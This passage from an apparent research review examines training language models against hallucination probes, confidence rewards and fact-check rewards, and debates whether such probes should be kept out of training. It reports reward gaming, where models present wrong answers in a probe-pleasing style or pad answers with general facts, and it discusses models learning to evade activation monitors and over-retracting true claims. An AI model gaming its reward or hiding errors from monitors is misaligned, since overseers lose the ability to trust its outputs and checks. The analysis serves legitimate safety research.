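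The table gives that conclusion little support. At strength 1, steering along the probe's direction raised accuracy by only 1.6 points over no steering, and most of the gap between it and the random vector arose because the random vector lowered accuracy. With about 100 puzzles, such a gap has a standard error of roughly 6 points. The 7-point gap before training, which the paper treats as noise, is nearly as large as this one.

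### Designs that keep the verifier

Yeung and Ramaswamy propose three ways to use the probe in training while the verifier still checks every answer.

In the most cautious one, the probe supplies only the baseline. The advantage of answer i is the verifier's reward minus the average probe score v of the other answers to the same puzzle:

A_i = r_i − average of v_j over the other answers

Suppose the other answers average 0.8. A correct equation then has an advantage of 0.2 and a wrong one −0.7. If the policy learned to push all probe scores to 1, these advantages would become 0 and −0.9. The difference stays at 0.9, so the policy gains nothing by inflating the probe's scores. The idea follows from the general rule for baselines, but it had not yet been tested in training.

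They tested a reward that multiplies the verifier's score by the probe's. A wrong equation can then receive at most 0.1, however well it scores on the probe. Among correct equations, the reward is still higher for those written in a style that the probe scores highly. Training with this reward gave 61.1% accuracy on the first equation, compared with 58.3% for ordinary training. The difference was not significant when they counted only one response per puzzle (p ≈ 0.18).

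In the last design, the policy writes eight answers, the probe selects four, and only those four are used to update the policy, with the verifier's reward. Accuracy was 59.8%, again not a significant gain. Using the probe only to select answers still changed the model's style. The model largely stopped writing several equations per response, and the average number fell from 1.83 to 0.91.

None of these runs collapsed, but all three designs require checking every training answer. Checking for invented names and dates would mean running the expensive web searches that a hallucination probe is meant to replace.

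### Rewards for confidence

Some researchers use neither a verifier nor a probe and reward a model simply for being confident. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, call their method Intuitor. It rewards self-certainty, which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from uniform. For one token and a vocabulary of V words, self-certainty is

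−(1/V) Σ log(V · p_j), summed over all words j

and the reward averages this over the answer. With a vocabulary of four words, equal probabilities give 0. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.43, and 0.97 with three times 0.01 gives 2.08. It makes no difference which word gets the 0.97, so a confident falsehood earns as much as a confident truth. The method relies on correct answers being more confident on average. For facts in long answers this link is fairly weak, and Obeso and colleagues' probes clearly outperformed measures of confidence there.

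Early results on mathematics were good. Zhao and colleagues used Intuitor to train Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 problems, which raised its accuracy on the MATH500 test from 54.4% to 61.2%. Training on the correct answers raised it to 63.6%. On a programming test, Intuitor raised accuracy from 9.3% to 15.3%, while training on correct answers lowered it to 8.5%.

The result depended on which model did the scoring. When a frozen copy of the base model computed the self-certainty, the policy began exploiting it around step 100 by appending a second, already solved problem to its answer, which raised the average confidence. Answers grew much longer, and accuracy collapsed. This did not happen when the current policy scored its own answers. A frozen copy removes any reward for changed activations, but gives the policy a fixed target to exploit. In the Countdown runs, a regularly updated scorer also gave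 no protection, although the probe itself stayed fixed.

Other versions of the reward failed in ways that follow from their formulas. Rewarding the total log-probability of an answer made answers short, because each extra token lowers the total. Rewarding the average per token made answers long. A reward for low entropy made a 1.5-billion-parameter model repeat a single character whatever the prompt. Zhao and colleagues also tried using self-certainty directly as a loss. Accuracy rose at first, but that model also collapsed.

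Later work found that the gains often do not last. *No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) tested self-certainty and two entropy rewards on several base models. Accuracy generally rose for about 20 training steps, then fell, eventually below its starting level. Most of the early gain came from following instructions better rather than reasoning better. As training continued, the models used fewer words such as "but" and "wait", which often mark a change of direction in an argument. Models that were already instruction-tuned gained little.

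This conflicts with Zhao and colleagues, who found that Intuitor held its peak accuracy over two passes through the training problems. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the results differ largely because of timing. It compares five rewards based on confidence or on agreement between answers. Performance eventually declined with all five, most slowly with self-certainty and majority voting. Training collapsed after about 1,000 steps even in the most stable settings.

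He and colleagues explain the decline with a simple model of majority voting, in which an answer earns 1 if it matches the model's most common answer and 0 otherwise. Let p be the probability of that answer and β the weight of the KL penalty. If training ran to its optimum with this reward, the new probability would be

p′ = p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 1, an answer that starts at 40% would rise to 64%, 83% and 93% over three rounds, whether or not it is right. Actual training moves only part of the way in each round. When He and colleagues used an entropy reward to train a model separately on each of 25 problems, it became more confident in the answer it already preferred on 22 of them. On the other three, its top answer changed from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once.

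The damage depends on the number of training problems. Majority voting did not cause collapse with 128 or fewer, but did with 512 or more. Small runs could help on other problems even when nearly all the majority answers in training were wrong. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) also finds that collapse depends on the number of problems, and that models that start out confident do not collapse. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) tries to prolong the gains by comparing an answer's certainty with that of other answers, instead of rewarding its average certainty.

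For hallucination, the effect on calibration matters as much as accuracy. Zhao and colleagues found that Intuitor's self-certainty separated right from wrong answers on MATH500 better than that of a model trained on correct answers. But their test compares only ranks, so it doesn't show whether the overall rise in confidence was justified. He and colleagues' mathematics implies that calibration must eventually get worse. Suppose a model's most common answer is right on 60 of 100 problems, and on average 60% of its samples agree with it. Agreement is then a well-calibrated measure of confidence. If training makes all samples agree without changing the most common answer, agreement rises to 100%, but the model is still right on only 60 problems.

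### Rewards from sparse autoencoders

A dense probe direction mixes correctness with style, so a cleaner internal signal might be harder to game. Sparse autoencoders could provide one. These small networks represent a model's activations using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a single concept, and a developer could reward the features that accompany correct answers.

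Published evidence is thin and comes partly from outside language models. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* tested internal features of Octo-Base, a model that controls a simulated robot. The features were associated with success, and choosing among candidate actions by their feature score raised that score well above chance, but it did not improve the robot's performance. In four test episodes, the ordinary model succeeded every time, while the version guided by the features succeeded only once, as did versions guided by random choices. Four episodes is a very small sample, and the experiment involved no training.

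There are informal reports of gains for language models on school mathematics, but those experiments used the features alongside a reward for correct answers, so they don't show that the features could replace that reward.

### Rewards from outside fact-checks

An exploitable reward does not have to come from inside the model. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama-3.1-8B with VeriScore, an automatic checker that splits an answer into claims and looks for evidence on the web. If F of an answer's T claims have support, the full reward is

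R = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ · (1 if a judge model prefers the answer to a reference answer, otherwise 0)

The terms stand for factual precision, detail and relevance. Chen and colleagues switched them on and off and averaged the results over six question sets. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which a separate judge model, GPT-4o, rated the trained model's answer above the original model's.

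| Reward | Claims supported | Supported per answer | Unsupported per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, λ = 0.01 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, λ = 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

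The reward for precision and detail produced the best factual scores but the least helpful answers. The model had learned to add true but general statements. An early version, when asked who Leon Wildes was, described him as an immigration attorney, stated that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

The formula for precision encourages this. Adding a claim that is true with probability q changes the expected precision term from F/(T + 1) to (F + q)/(T + 2), which is an increase only if q exceeds F/(T + 1). If nine of an answer's ten claims are supported, a new claim must be more than 82% likely to be true to raise the term. A well-known fact about immigration law easily meets that threshold, but an obscure fact about Wildes may not.

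Chen and colleagues warn that rewarding precision alone can also make answers much shorter, since one correct fact is easier to produce than fifty. Their table doesn't show this in the precision-only run, where the number of supported claims rose. This may be because the reward adds 1 to the denominator, so a single correct claim scores only 0.5, compared with 0.91 for ten out of ten. Answers did get shorter when they fine-tuned the model on its most precise answers. Precision rose to 55.9%, but supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5. When they instead trained on pairs of answers of similar length, supported claims rose to 25.7. The win rate still fell to 37.8%, so controlling length did not keep the answers helpful.

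The relevance term worked better. Rewarding relevance together with precision halved unsupported claims and raised supported claims by 23%, and the judge slightly preferred the new answers. This is good but not conclusive evidence that reinforcement learning can remove errors. Both the reward and the final test used versions of VeriScore, which could miss vague falsehoods, and no human checked the answers.

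*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) applies a similar check to the reasoning that precedes an answer. It adds the average factuality of the reasoning sentences to a reward for a correct final answer. Padding the reasoning with true sentences can raise this average, as padding can with averaged token scores, but the effect is limited because padding alone cannot earn the reward for a correct answer.

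### Refusing too often

Vagueness and brevity make an answer less useful, and refusal is the extreme case. A reward equal to minus a hallucination probe's score would give "I don't know" nearly the maximum reward on any question. If a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly and 60 wrongly, refusing all of them removes every hallucination but also loses 40 correct answers. Refusing only the 60 would be an improvement, but refusing the other 40 as well is probe gaming, because it raises the reward while making the model less informative.

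No one appears to have measured whether training on a hallucination probe makes models refuse questions they should answer. Cheang and colleagues and Ridder and colleagues fine-tuned models in other ways, and some of those models refused many questions they should have answered.

Chen and colleagues' reward has the opposite weakness. An answer with no claims earns nothing for precision or detail. A single guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.05 on average for precision, so it pays to guess. A developer who can check answers can set the balance directly, by giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −c for a wrong answer. Answering then pays only if the chance p of being right satisfies

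p − (1 − p) · c > 0, or p > c / (1 + c)

With c = 1, the model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with c = 3, when it is more than 75% likely. A probe alone can't provide this balance because it gives no credit for a correct answer that the model withheld.

### Gaming or obfuscation

If the scorer is fixed or external and reward rises without an improvement in quality, the increase must come from changes in the text the model writes. Intuitor's run with a frozen scorer and the irrelevant facts in Chen and colleagues' experiments are therefore clear cases of gaming, though neither involved a hallucination probe.

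The Countdown runs also involved gaming, since the model presented wrong equations in the style of a correct solution. It is unclear whether they also involved obfuscation, because the scorer's activations changed along with the policy's. Yeung and Ramaswamy could test this by running the outcome-trained model over run A's final answers. If the probe still scored them near 0.99, the text alone would explain the reward. A much lower score would mean the activations had shifted too.

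Confidence rewards come closest to obfuscation. When a model initially prefers a wrong answer, training can leave the error uncorrected while removing the disagreement between samples that would have revealed it. Semantic entropy, which relies on that disagreement, would then miss the error. A probe might still find a signal in the activations after it has disappeared from the outputs. None of these experiments tested for that, so none demonstrates obfuscation in the strict sense.

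## Rewarding corrections with probes on a frozen copy

None of the rewards in the previous section came from a hallucination probe. The closest published experiment is the Goodfire study, in which Prasad and colleagues trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open 12-billion-parameter model from Google, to correct its own long answers. In February 2026, they reported 58% fewer hallucinations, and their probes still worked on the trained model. However, most of the reduction depends on running the probes while the model answers. The reward also came only from probes that grade corrections, not from the probe that detects hallucinations.

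### Finding, answering and grading doubtful claims

To get labels for the probes, the researchers had the original model write four answers to each of about 21,000 prompts from LongFact++, Obeso and colleagues' prompt set. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model, split the answers into checkable claims, about 65 per answer, and looked up each claim on the web twice. It marked 65.5% of the nearly 5 million claims as supported and 22.9% as unsupported, and lacked enough information to judge the rest.

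The researchers then showed Gemma its unsupported claims one at a time and told it that a grader had flagged something in a student's answer. Gemma had to write a short continuation that maintained the claim, corrected it with a replacement, or retracted it without one. It maintained 39.5% of these false claims, corrected 47.7% and retracted 12.8%. Of the corrections that Gemini graded, 14.7% fixed the error without adding a new one, and 69.4% of the retractions withdrew the right thing.

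These labels produced four probes, which work in sequence:

1. The localisation probe marks each stretch of text that makes a checkable claim.
2. The classification probe estimates whether the claim is hallucinated and flags it if the score is at least 0.7.
3. The policy replies to the flagged claim by maintaining, correcting or retracting it.
4. A correction probe or a retraction probe, depending on the reply, estimates whether the reply succeeded.

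All four probes are more complex than the linear probes described earlier. The localisation probe is a small four-layer transformer, and the others use attention to combine activations from many tokens. During the policy's training, all four read activations from a frozen copy of the original model, so no update could raise the reward by changing activations on unchanged text. After training, they read the policy's own activations, which avoids running a second model.

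### The reward for a reply

Each training step used 32,768 replies, 32 for each of 1,024 flagged claims. In outline, a reply's reward is

r = probe score × legible × substantive

The frozen copy acts as a judge and scores the reply 0 or 1 on each of the last two factors. A reply is legible if it is coherent English, and substantive if it states exactly what was wrong and, when it is a correction, gives a specific replacement. The judge does not check whether the replacement is true.

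The full rules also give −0.2 to a reply that is illegible, badly formatted or too long, and 0 to one that mentions "the student" or does not match its label. The researchers clip the probe's score to between 0.1 and 0.95. Raising a score from 0.95 to 0.99 therefore adds no reward, which weakens the incentive to look for wording that the probe scores too highly. A KL penalty keeps the policy close to a reference model, but the current policy replaces that reference every 192 steps, so the penalty does not limit the total change.

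Retracting is easier than correcting, so the policy could have learned to retract everything. To prevent this, Prasad and colleagues aimed for 60% corrections and 40% retractions. A retraction with probe score q earns

r = 0.65 × clip(q − λ, 0.1, 0.95)

and λ, which starts at 0, changes at each step by

Δλ = 0.2 × (share of retractions − 0.4)

If 70% of replies are retractions, λ rises by 0.06. A retraction that scores 0.9 on the probe then receives a reward of 0.546 instead of 0.585. Neither the deduction nor the factor of 0.65 applies to corrections, although a stricter judge caps less specific corrections at 0.65.

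Maintaining a claim always earns 0, even when the claim is true and the classification probe was wrong to flag it.

### What the policy learned in 360 steps

The table averages the published results over three random seeds. Each flagged claim has one sampled reply, and the answers do not include the replies.

| Training step | Hallucinations per answer | Flagged errors fixed | Flagged errors retracted | Wrongly flagged claims left unchanged |
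|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.5 | 4% | 13% | 37% |
| 60 | 17.5 | 3% | 50% | 5% |
| 96 | 17.3 | 10% | 21% | under 1% |
| 180 | 16.4 | 12% | 32% | 1% |
| 360 | 15.8 | 17% | 36% | 0% |

As the researchers had feared, the policy had learned to retract by step 60, and its corrections had become slightly less successful. The penalty on retractions then took effect, and the share of errors fixed rose. The share of errors either fixed or retracted was a little over half at both step 60 and step 360, so the later training mainly replaced retractions with corrections.

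The last column shows a drawback. The original model defended 37% of the true claims that the probe had wrongly flagged, but the trained policy defended none, because it had learned that defending a flagged claim never improved its reward.

The answers themselves also contained 10% fewer hallucinations by step 360, even though writing fewer false claims could not raise the policy's reward. Training compared each reply only with the other 31 replies to the same claim. Practice at correcting errors may have made the policy more careful in general. Fine-tuning Gemma to imitate the replies used to fit the reward probes left the number of hallucinations in its answers unchanged. That comparison used only one seed, and the researchers did not run a control with shuffled rewards.

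The trained policy made almost as many claims per answer as the original model (63.4 versus 63.6), so the reduction did not come from making fewer claims. The unsupported share fell from about 28% to 25%. Gemini preferred the trained policy's answer in 50.9% of pairs, which suggests that the answers did not become noticeably vaguer.

Unlike Obeso and colleagues, Prasad and colleagues don't count claims for which the web search found too little information, so a policy would appear to improve if it replaced invented claims that can be refuted with ones that can't be checked. Their full results don't show how many claims were uncheckable after training.

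### Where the 58% comes from

The headline figure applies to a system in which the probes interrupt the trained policy as it generates text. When the classification probe flags a claim, the policy generates 32 replies. The system finds the most common action among them, such as retracting the claim, and inserts the reply of that type with the highest reward probe score. The policy then continues from the amended text.

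The original model makes 17.5 unsupported claims per answer. Training alone lowers this to 15.8, which accounts for 10 points of the 58% reduction. Inserting the replies lowers it further to 9.6, which accounts for another 35 points, because the policy makes fewer false claims when its own corrections are in the context. The replies also fix or retract 3.1 of the remaining errors per answer but alter 0.9 true claims. If each altered true claim counts as a new error, the total is 7.4, which accounts for the last 13 points.

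So 48 of the 58 points depend on running the probes at test time. The following comparison shows that some of that benefit is available without training. The net counts are calculated from the published results in the same way.

| System | Net hallucinations per answer | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original model alone | 17.5 | – |
| Trained policy alone | 15.8 | 10% |
| Original model with probes and inserted replies | 12.0 | 31% |
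| Model fine-tuned on replies, with probes and inserted replies (one seed) | 10.6 | 39% |
| Trained policy with probes and inserted replies | 7.6 | 57% |
| The same, choosing the best of 32 replies | 7.4 | 58% |

A developer can therefore get more than half of the headline reduction without training the model. Reinforcement learning adds a substantial gain of about 26 points on top of the probes, and choosing among 32 replies adds only one more point.

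Inserted replies can also disrupt the rest of an answer. In about 3% of answers, an early, mistaken reply contradicted the premise of the user's question, and the policy then refused to continue or kept retracting its own text. In one case, it corrected a detail about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real Supreme Court case, and later wrote that it had never heard of the case.

### Whether the classification probe still worked

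On validation data, the classification probe had an AUROC of 0.94. At test time, with replies inserted into the trained policy's answers, it caught 56% of the hallucinations. These figures are not comparable, so they don't show that the probe got worse. The validation test used claim boundaries from Gemini and activations from the original model. The test-time measurement used boundaries found by the localisation probe, the policy's own activations and a fixed threshold of 0.7.

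The original model's recall at the same threshold is a better baseline. Prasad and colleagues don't report it, but it can be calculated from the counts in their appendix.

| | Original model | Trained policy | Original model, replies inserted | Trained policy, replies inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations per answer | 17.5 | 15.8 | 13.0 | 9.7 |
| …caught by the probe | 10.9 | 9.6 | 8.0 | 5.4 |
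| …missed by the probe | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Recall | 62% | 61% | 62% | 56% |
| Precision | 90% | 88% | 87% | 85% |

Recall hardly changed without inserted replies and fell by 6 points with them. The number of missed errors fell on all three seeds in both cases. If training had only hidden errors from the probe, that number would have risen, because errors would have moved from the "caught" row to the "missed" row. The lower recall therefore looks like the selection effect, in which training removes detectable errors faster than others.

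This is good evidence that obfuscation does not explain the reduction, but much weaker evidence that a hallucination probe can withstand training, because the policy had no incentive to evade this one. The classification probe selected which claims needed a reply, and its score never entered the reward. The table does show that the probe remained usable after 360 steps of reinforcement learning for another purpose. The policy's next-token probabilities also stayed close to the original model's, with an average KL divergence below 0.02 per token. Tsatsos likewise found that reinforcement learning barely changed activations, so the probe might have remained usable after similar training without special safeguards.

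### Whether the reward probes still worked

The correction and retraction probes are a more relevant test because training did optimise against their scores. Prasad and colleagues used these probes to pick the best of 32 replies from the trained policy, running them once on the policy's activations and once on the original model's. They describe this as a single-seed comparison, but their appendix lists three seeds. On average, the chosen replies fixed or retracted 55.3% of caught errors with the policy's activations and 55.5% with the original model's. The largest difference on any seed was 0.7 points.

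This comparison keeps the text the same and changes only the activations, as a test for obfuscation requires, but it is not very sensitive. A single reply from the trained policy, chosen without any probe, already succeeds 52.2% of the time, so using the probes to pick from 32 replies adds only about 3 points. If the probes could no longer rank replies from the policy's activations at all, the success rate might have fallen by no more than that. On the original model, the same procedure raised success from 17% to 31%, which left far more room to detect a failure. An AUROC for each set of activations would have been more informative.

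A comparison of rankings also can't detect a shift that raises every score. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) gives an example from reinforcement learning that rewards checkable answers, which can teach a model to bluff. A probe fitted to the original model predicted whether a problem's answer could be derived, with positive scores meaning it could. In ten training runs that collapsed, none of which used a probe in the reward, this probe still ranked the problems well, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. But its average score for underivable problems rose to between +2 and +13, so its original cutoff no longer separated them from derivable ones.

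Goodfire's classification probe shows no such shift, since its recall at a fixed threshold held up. There is no equivalent check for the reward probes. The researchers also did not fit new probes to the trained policy, although this matters less when the old probes still seem to work.

Prasad and colleagues conclude that the behaviour was easier for the policy to learn than evading the probe, which fits the results, because Gemini judged far more replies successful after training. They also conclude that the frozen copy, together with the constraints on the text, is an effective safeguard. Testing that would require another run with the reward probes applied to the policy's own activations. An ordinary policy gradient would omit the activation term in that run too, so the probes might have kept working equally well. The researchers accept that further optimisation could change the outcome.

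### What counts as a fixed error

A model can still game probes that run on a frozen copy, so the quality of its replies has to be checked too. In the Countdown runs, the reward rose while accuracy collapsed. In the runs that rewarded corrections, the share of flagged errors that Gemini judged fixed or retracted rose from 17% to 52%, which rules out a similar collapse. The full results don't include the average probe score of the final replies, so it is unclear whether the probes had begun to overrate them.

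The appendix prints 20 randomly chosen replies with Gemini's grades. Seven count as fixed, and in all seven the policy denies the specific claim and then makes a true but general statement. For instance, it had cited a 1984 book called *Machine learning* by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. In its reply, the policy denied that the book existed and added that Valiant had published this work in a series of research papers. That is true, but it doesn't name the 1984 paper a reader would want, "A Theory of the Learnable". In another answer, the policy replaced an invented traffic accident with the usual medical causes of severe fluid loss.

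These replies do remove false information, and an invented citation often has no true counterpart to replace it. But they resemble the general facts about immigration law in Chen and colleagues' experiment, and most do little more than a retraction would. In this small sample, "fixed" mostly means that the policy withdrew the claim and added some background.

Four more of the 20 replies retracted the wrong thing. In one, the policy had invented details about *Eisner v. Macomber*, a well-known Supreme Court case on taxing stock dividends, but it doubted that the case itself existed. In another, it claimed not to recognise the Soft Actor-Critic algorithm, a standard reinforcement learning method, when its actual mistakes were about the conference and the list of authors. A policy rewarded for admitting ignorance can do so too readily, and a user who trusts such a retraction will be misled again.

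One weakness of the grades is that Gemini 2.5 Pro both labelled the data for all four probes and graded the final results, using largely the same prompts. If Gemini tends to accept a certain kind of vague correction, the probes will learn to score it highly, the policy will learn to write it, and the evaluation will count it as a success. The researchers checked more than 500 random examples by hand but report no rate of agreement. Grades from a different model or human fact-checkers would be a stronger test.

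Gemma's ratings of its own replies could not have replaced the probes. When the original model wrote 256 replies to each flagged error, selecting one with the probes yielded a successful reply 34% of the time, compared with 22% when using Gemma's own ratings from 1 to 10. In an earlier version of the project, the researchers trained a policy on such ratings, and it hallucinated more. They did not repeat that run with the final method.

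### Costs

The case for probes is largely that they cost less. Prasad and colleagues estimate that computing the probe rewards for the first 300 steps cost $3,818. Having Gemini check the same replies would have cost at least $344,064, because each step would have needed 32,768 web searches at 3.5 cents each, or about $1,147. Goodfire's claim that its method is about 90 times cheaper comes from this comparison.

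The comparison leaves out the cost of labelling the probes' training data. Gemini checked nearly 5 million claims twice, in batches of ten, which took about a million requests. It also graded about 660,000 replies. If each request cost the same 3.5 cents, the labels cost roughly $58,000. A first training run with probes would then be five or six times cheaper than one with Gemini, not 90 times. The saving would grow if a developer reused the probes for further runs and they still worked on the new models.

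### Replications and the company's claims

There appears to be no independent replication so far, though an informal one could easily have gone unnoticed. Goodfire sells Silico, a research platform on which an AI agent plans and runs experiments on models, for $1,000 a month. The show notes for *Thinking in Silico*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution with Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, list *Features as Rewards* among the company's earlier work. They also describe several projects done on Silico, but none of these reproduces the hallucination experiment.

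Goodfire has a commercial interest in the result. According to the same notes, it raised $150 million in February 2026, the month the study appeared. Its *Understand and debug your AI model* promotes Silico alongside the 58% figure. Its *Large Language Models* compares the reduction to the jump from GPT-4o to GPT-5 and attributes it to training with probe rewards, without mentioning that the probes must keep running for this reduction. A customer who deployed only the trained weights should expect a reduction of about 10%.

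The claim of no degradation on standard benchmarks is also slightly overstated. Most scores moved by a point or less, but MMLU fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. The score on the MATH benchmark was unchanged, but this is weak evidence about mathematical ability because the original model scored 23.3% in Goodfire's set-up, while Google reports 83.8%.

Goodfire has published enough detail for readers to see most of these limits. It also hosts a viewer that shows selected answers before and after training, with the detected hallucinations and the replies marked, so outsiders can check individual claims. According to The Cognitive Revolution, Balsam himself describes the wider evidence on training against probes as mixed. He says that models sometimes evade the probe and sometimes don't, and that findings from preference training may not hold in long runs of reinforcement learning.

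## Whether hallucination probes should be kept out of training

In July 2026, Goodfire opened a private beta of Silico and announced that the platform had reproduced the company's hallucination method. Critics on Twitter joked that Goodfire had finally built the "Most Forbidden Technique", according to *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* (2026), a literature review from the research group Aether. The name comes from a rule that developers should never train a model on the tools they use to inspect it. The rule's supporters mainly worry about AI systems that deceive their developers, so it is unclear how far the rule applies to invented dates and citations.

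### Why a check should stay out of training

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, argued in 2022 that training against a detector of bad thoughts produces partly better thoughts and partly bad thoughts that are harder to detect. In *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz turned this into a rule that developers should train only on a model's final output, never on how the model arrived at it or on a technique for analysing that process. His reasoning was that developers need the technique to detect misbehaviour, and training on it teaches the model to defeat it.

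The case for keeping a probe out of training is largely that its score can then provide evidence of whether errors were removed or hidden. Suppose a developer thinks the two outcomes are equally likely, and that a probe kept out of training would show fewer flags in 90% of the runs that removed errors and 20% of the runs that hid them. If the probe shows fewer flags, the chance that the errors are gone rises from 50% to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or 82%. The probe used in training shows fewer flags in almost every run, whether errors were removed or hidden, so its score leaves the chance at 50%. Even if training usually removes errors, the developer can't tell from that score whether it did so this time.

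*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026), a LessWrong post about both probes and monitors of a model's written reasoning (its chain of thought, or CoT), therefore recommends using some of the available measures for training and keeping others for evaluation. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher known for his AI forecasts, says developers can train on some measures if they leave another one untouched and don't train on anything remotely similar to it. The review treats this kind of rule as the real red line.

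The probe kept for checking is much less informative if it shares most of the training probe's blind spots. It might then show fewer flags in 70% of the runs that only hid errors, so a drop in flags would raise the chance of real improvement to just 56%. The review notes that two measures can be similar because they both degrade when training targets one of them, or because they miss the same misbehaviour from the start. Two hallucination probes fitted to the same web-search labels may well share blind spots, such as vague falsehoods without names or dates, even if they read different layers.

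### The case for using internals

Nanda objects to refitting probes during training but defends research on using model internals in training. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes his argument that training on either behaviour or internals optimises a stand-in for what developers want, such as a rater's approval or a probe's score. He sees no fundamental reason to allow training on behaviour but forbid training on internals, and thinks whether to train on internals depends on facts that nobody has established. His argument applies well to hallucination, because rewarding answers that look good to raters may be part of why models invent citations.

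Bronson Schoen, another AI safety researcher, replied that training on behaviour differs from training on activations in what developers can still check afterwards. A developer who trains on behaviour can still examine the model's reasoning, and then its activations. If a developer trains on the activations and the bad signs disappear, the obvious worry is that the activations now hide them. Schoen also expects developers to adopt any useful method until someone proves that it causes obfuscation, which he considers the wrong burden of proof.

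Nanda answered that training may break some ways of using a model's internals and leave others intact. If linear probes fail, nonlinear ones may still work, and so may probes for other concepts. He also thinks that evidence of obfuscation is not enough to condemn a method. Critics would have to show either that the method failed at its job and only broke the evaluation, or that the tool it broke was useful. At the time, he thought misuse detection with probes was the only use of internals that researchers had shown to be important.

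Hallucination probes arguably meet that standard, because those of Obeso and colleagues detect invented entities much better than confidence measures do. Training against them could therefore mean losing a useful detector. But Schoen's chain from behaviour to reasoning to activations leaves out a check that is possible for hallucinations: comparing the claim with the facts.

Tom McGrath, a co-founder of Goodfire, makes the company's case in *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026). He accepts that a model will learn to fool a probe if developers simply send gradients through it. His principle is to avoid fighting gradient descent. Suppose a model learns mathematics from text written in pirate-speak, and the developer removes the "pirate" direction from each update. Training on the text still rewards pirate-speak, so the model eventually learns another way to represent it. For hallucination,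 the equivalent mistake would be to penalise the probe's score while the rest of the training still rewards confidently making things up.

McGrath also suggests using one set of interpretability tools for training and a different set for testing. Training tools run constantly, so they have to use little compute. Testing happens less often, so developers could use slower tools that need more compute, such as activation oracles. These are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. He concedes that the most successful tools so far rely on shared assumptions about how models represent information, which limits how independent the two sets can be. He also calls the proposed solutions hypothetical and says they would need extensive testing before anyone used them in a frontier training run.

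A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* (2026) replied that the training pressure moves into the parts of the model that nobody understands. McGrath's split doesn't rule this out. A tool that is expensive to run is a useful check only if it detects errors that the cheap one misses. Developers could test this by training a small model to evade the cheap tool and then running the expensive one on it.

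### Separating the reader from the learner

Steven Byrnes, in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz about language models. He calls the straightforward version of this training "almost definitely a very bad idea" unless interpretability becomes so good that models can't hide bad thoughts from it, which he considers unlikely. But he defends research on a different design, inspired by the human brain.

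People feel bad when they believe a friend is suffering, even if they see and hear nothing of it. Byrnes infers that the brain's reward can depend on what a person believes, much as a training reward can depend on a probe. He argues that this doesn't normally corrupt the beliefs because the brain stores and updates beliefs and desires separately. Because of this separation, which language models lack, the reward changes what people want but does not directly change what they believe, so it creates no gradient that would make beliefs harder to read.

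A frozen copy provides some protection, because training doesn't change the activations used to compute the reward. Byrnes later added the correction that the reward will still reinforce a deceptive plan that happens not to trigger the alarm. The same applies to a hallucination probe, where it amounts to probe gaming.

The frozen copy also makes it hard to say what Mowshowitz's rule forbids. One reader of Nanda's post observed that developers have long used reward models that are themselves a kind of probe, since they put a linear layer on top of a language model's final activations. Like these reward models, a hallucination probe on a frozen copy gives a score that depends only on the text. So a developer who uses it trains on the model's output, as the rule permits, but with a scorer that reads the frozen copy's internals. The argument from evidence is clearer, because any scorer is a poor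 independent check on a model that has learned to score well on it.

A LessWrong proposal, *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique?*, suggests training against interpretability tools last and running safety evaluations on a copy saved beforehand. Otherwise, later training for new abilities would create new bad behaviour, and repeated rounds of training against the tools would select for whatever they miss. The idea suits hidden aims better than factual errors, because the earlier copy might reveal aims that the final model shares but can't show how often the final model invents a date.

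### How far the argument applies to hallucination

Developers may be able to detect deception only by inspecting the model, because a deceptive answer can look the same as a good one when the model's aims are hidden. But they can check a birth date or a citation against outside sources. At the rate Obeso and colleagues reported, checking 1,000 long answers by web search would cost about $700. A developer who uses a probe in training, and so gives it up as a test, can therefore still find out whether training worked, although web search will not settle every claim.

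The probe can also flag individual answers that are likely to be wrong, and this use is harder to replace. Fact-checking 1,000 sample answers measures the error rate, but it doesn't show whether the answer on a user's screen is wrong. If training makes the probe unreliable, a developer who has verified that errors fell by half still has no cheap way to flag the remaining errors.

Another reason the review gives for treating hallucination differently is that honest answers are easy to find, since a model can state the facts it knows and otherwise admit ignorance. According to the review, Gupta and Jenner found that language models can learn to escape some activation monitors when training rewards them for it. Training in that setting rewarded the very behaviour the monitor was meant to detect, so no honest answer could earn the reward. If training penalises only hallucination, "I don't know"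 remains a good answer.

But the review's argument depends on the rest of the reward. Suppose a rater who can't check facts prefers specific answers, and the developer subtracts a weighted probe score from the rater's score. With invented numbers, the totals might look like this.

| Answer | Rater's score | Probe's score | Total, weight 2 | Total, weight 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented year | 1.0 | 0.9 | −0.8 | −6.2 |
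| Same invention in vaguer words | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.7 |
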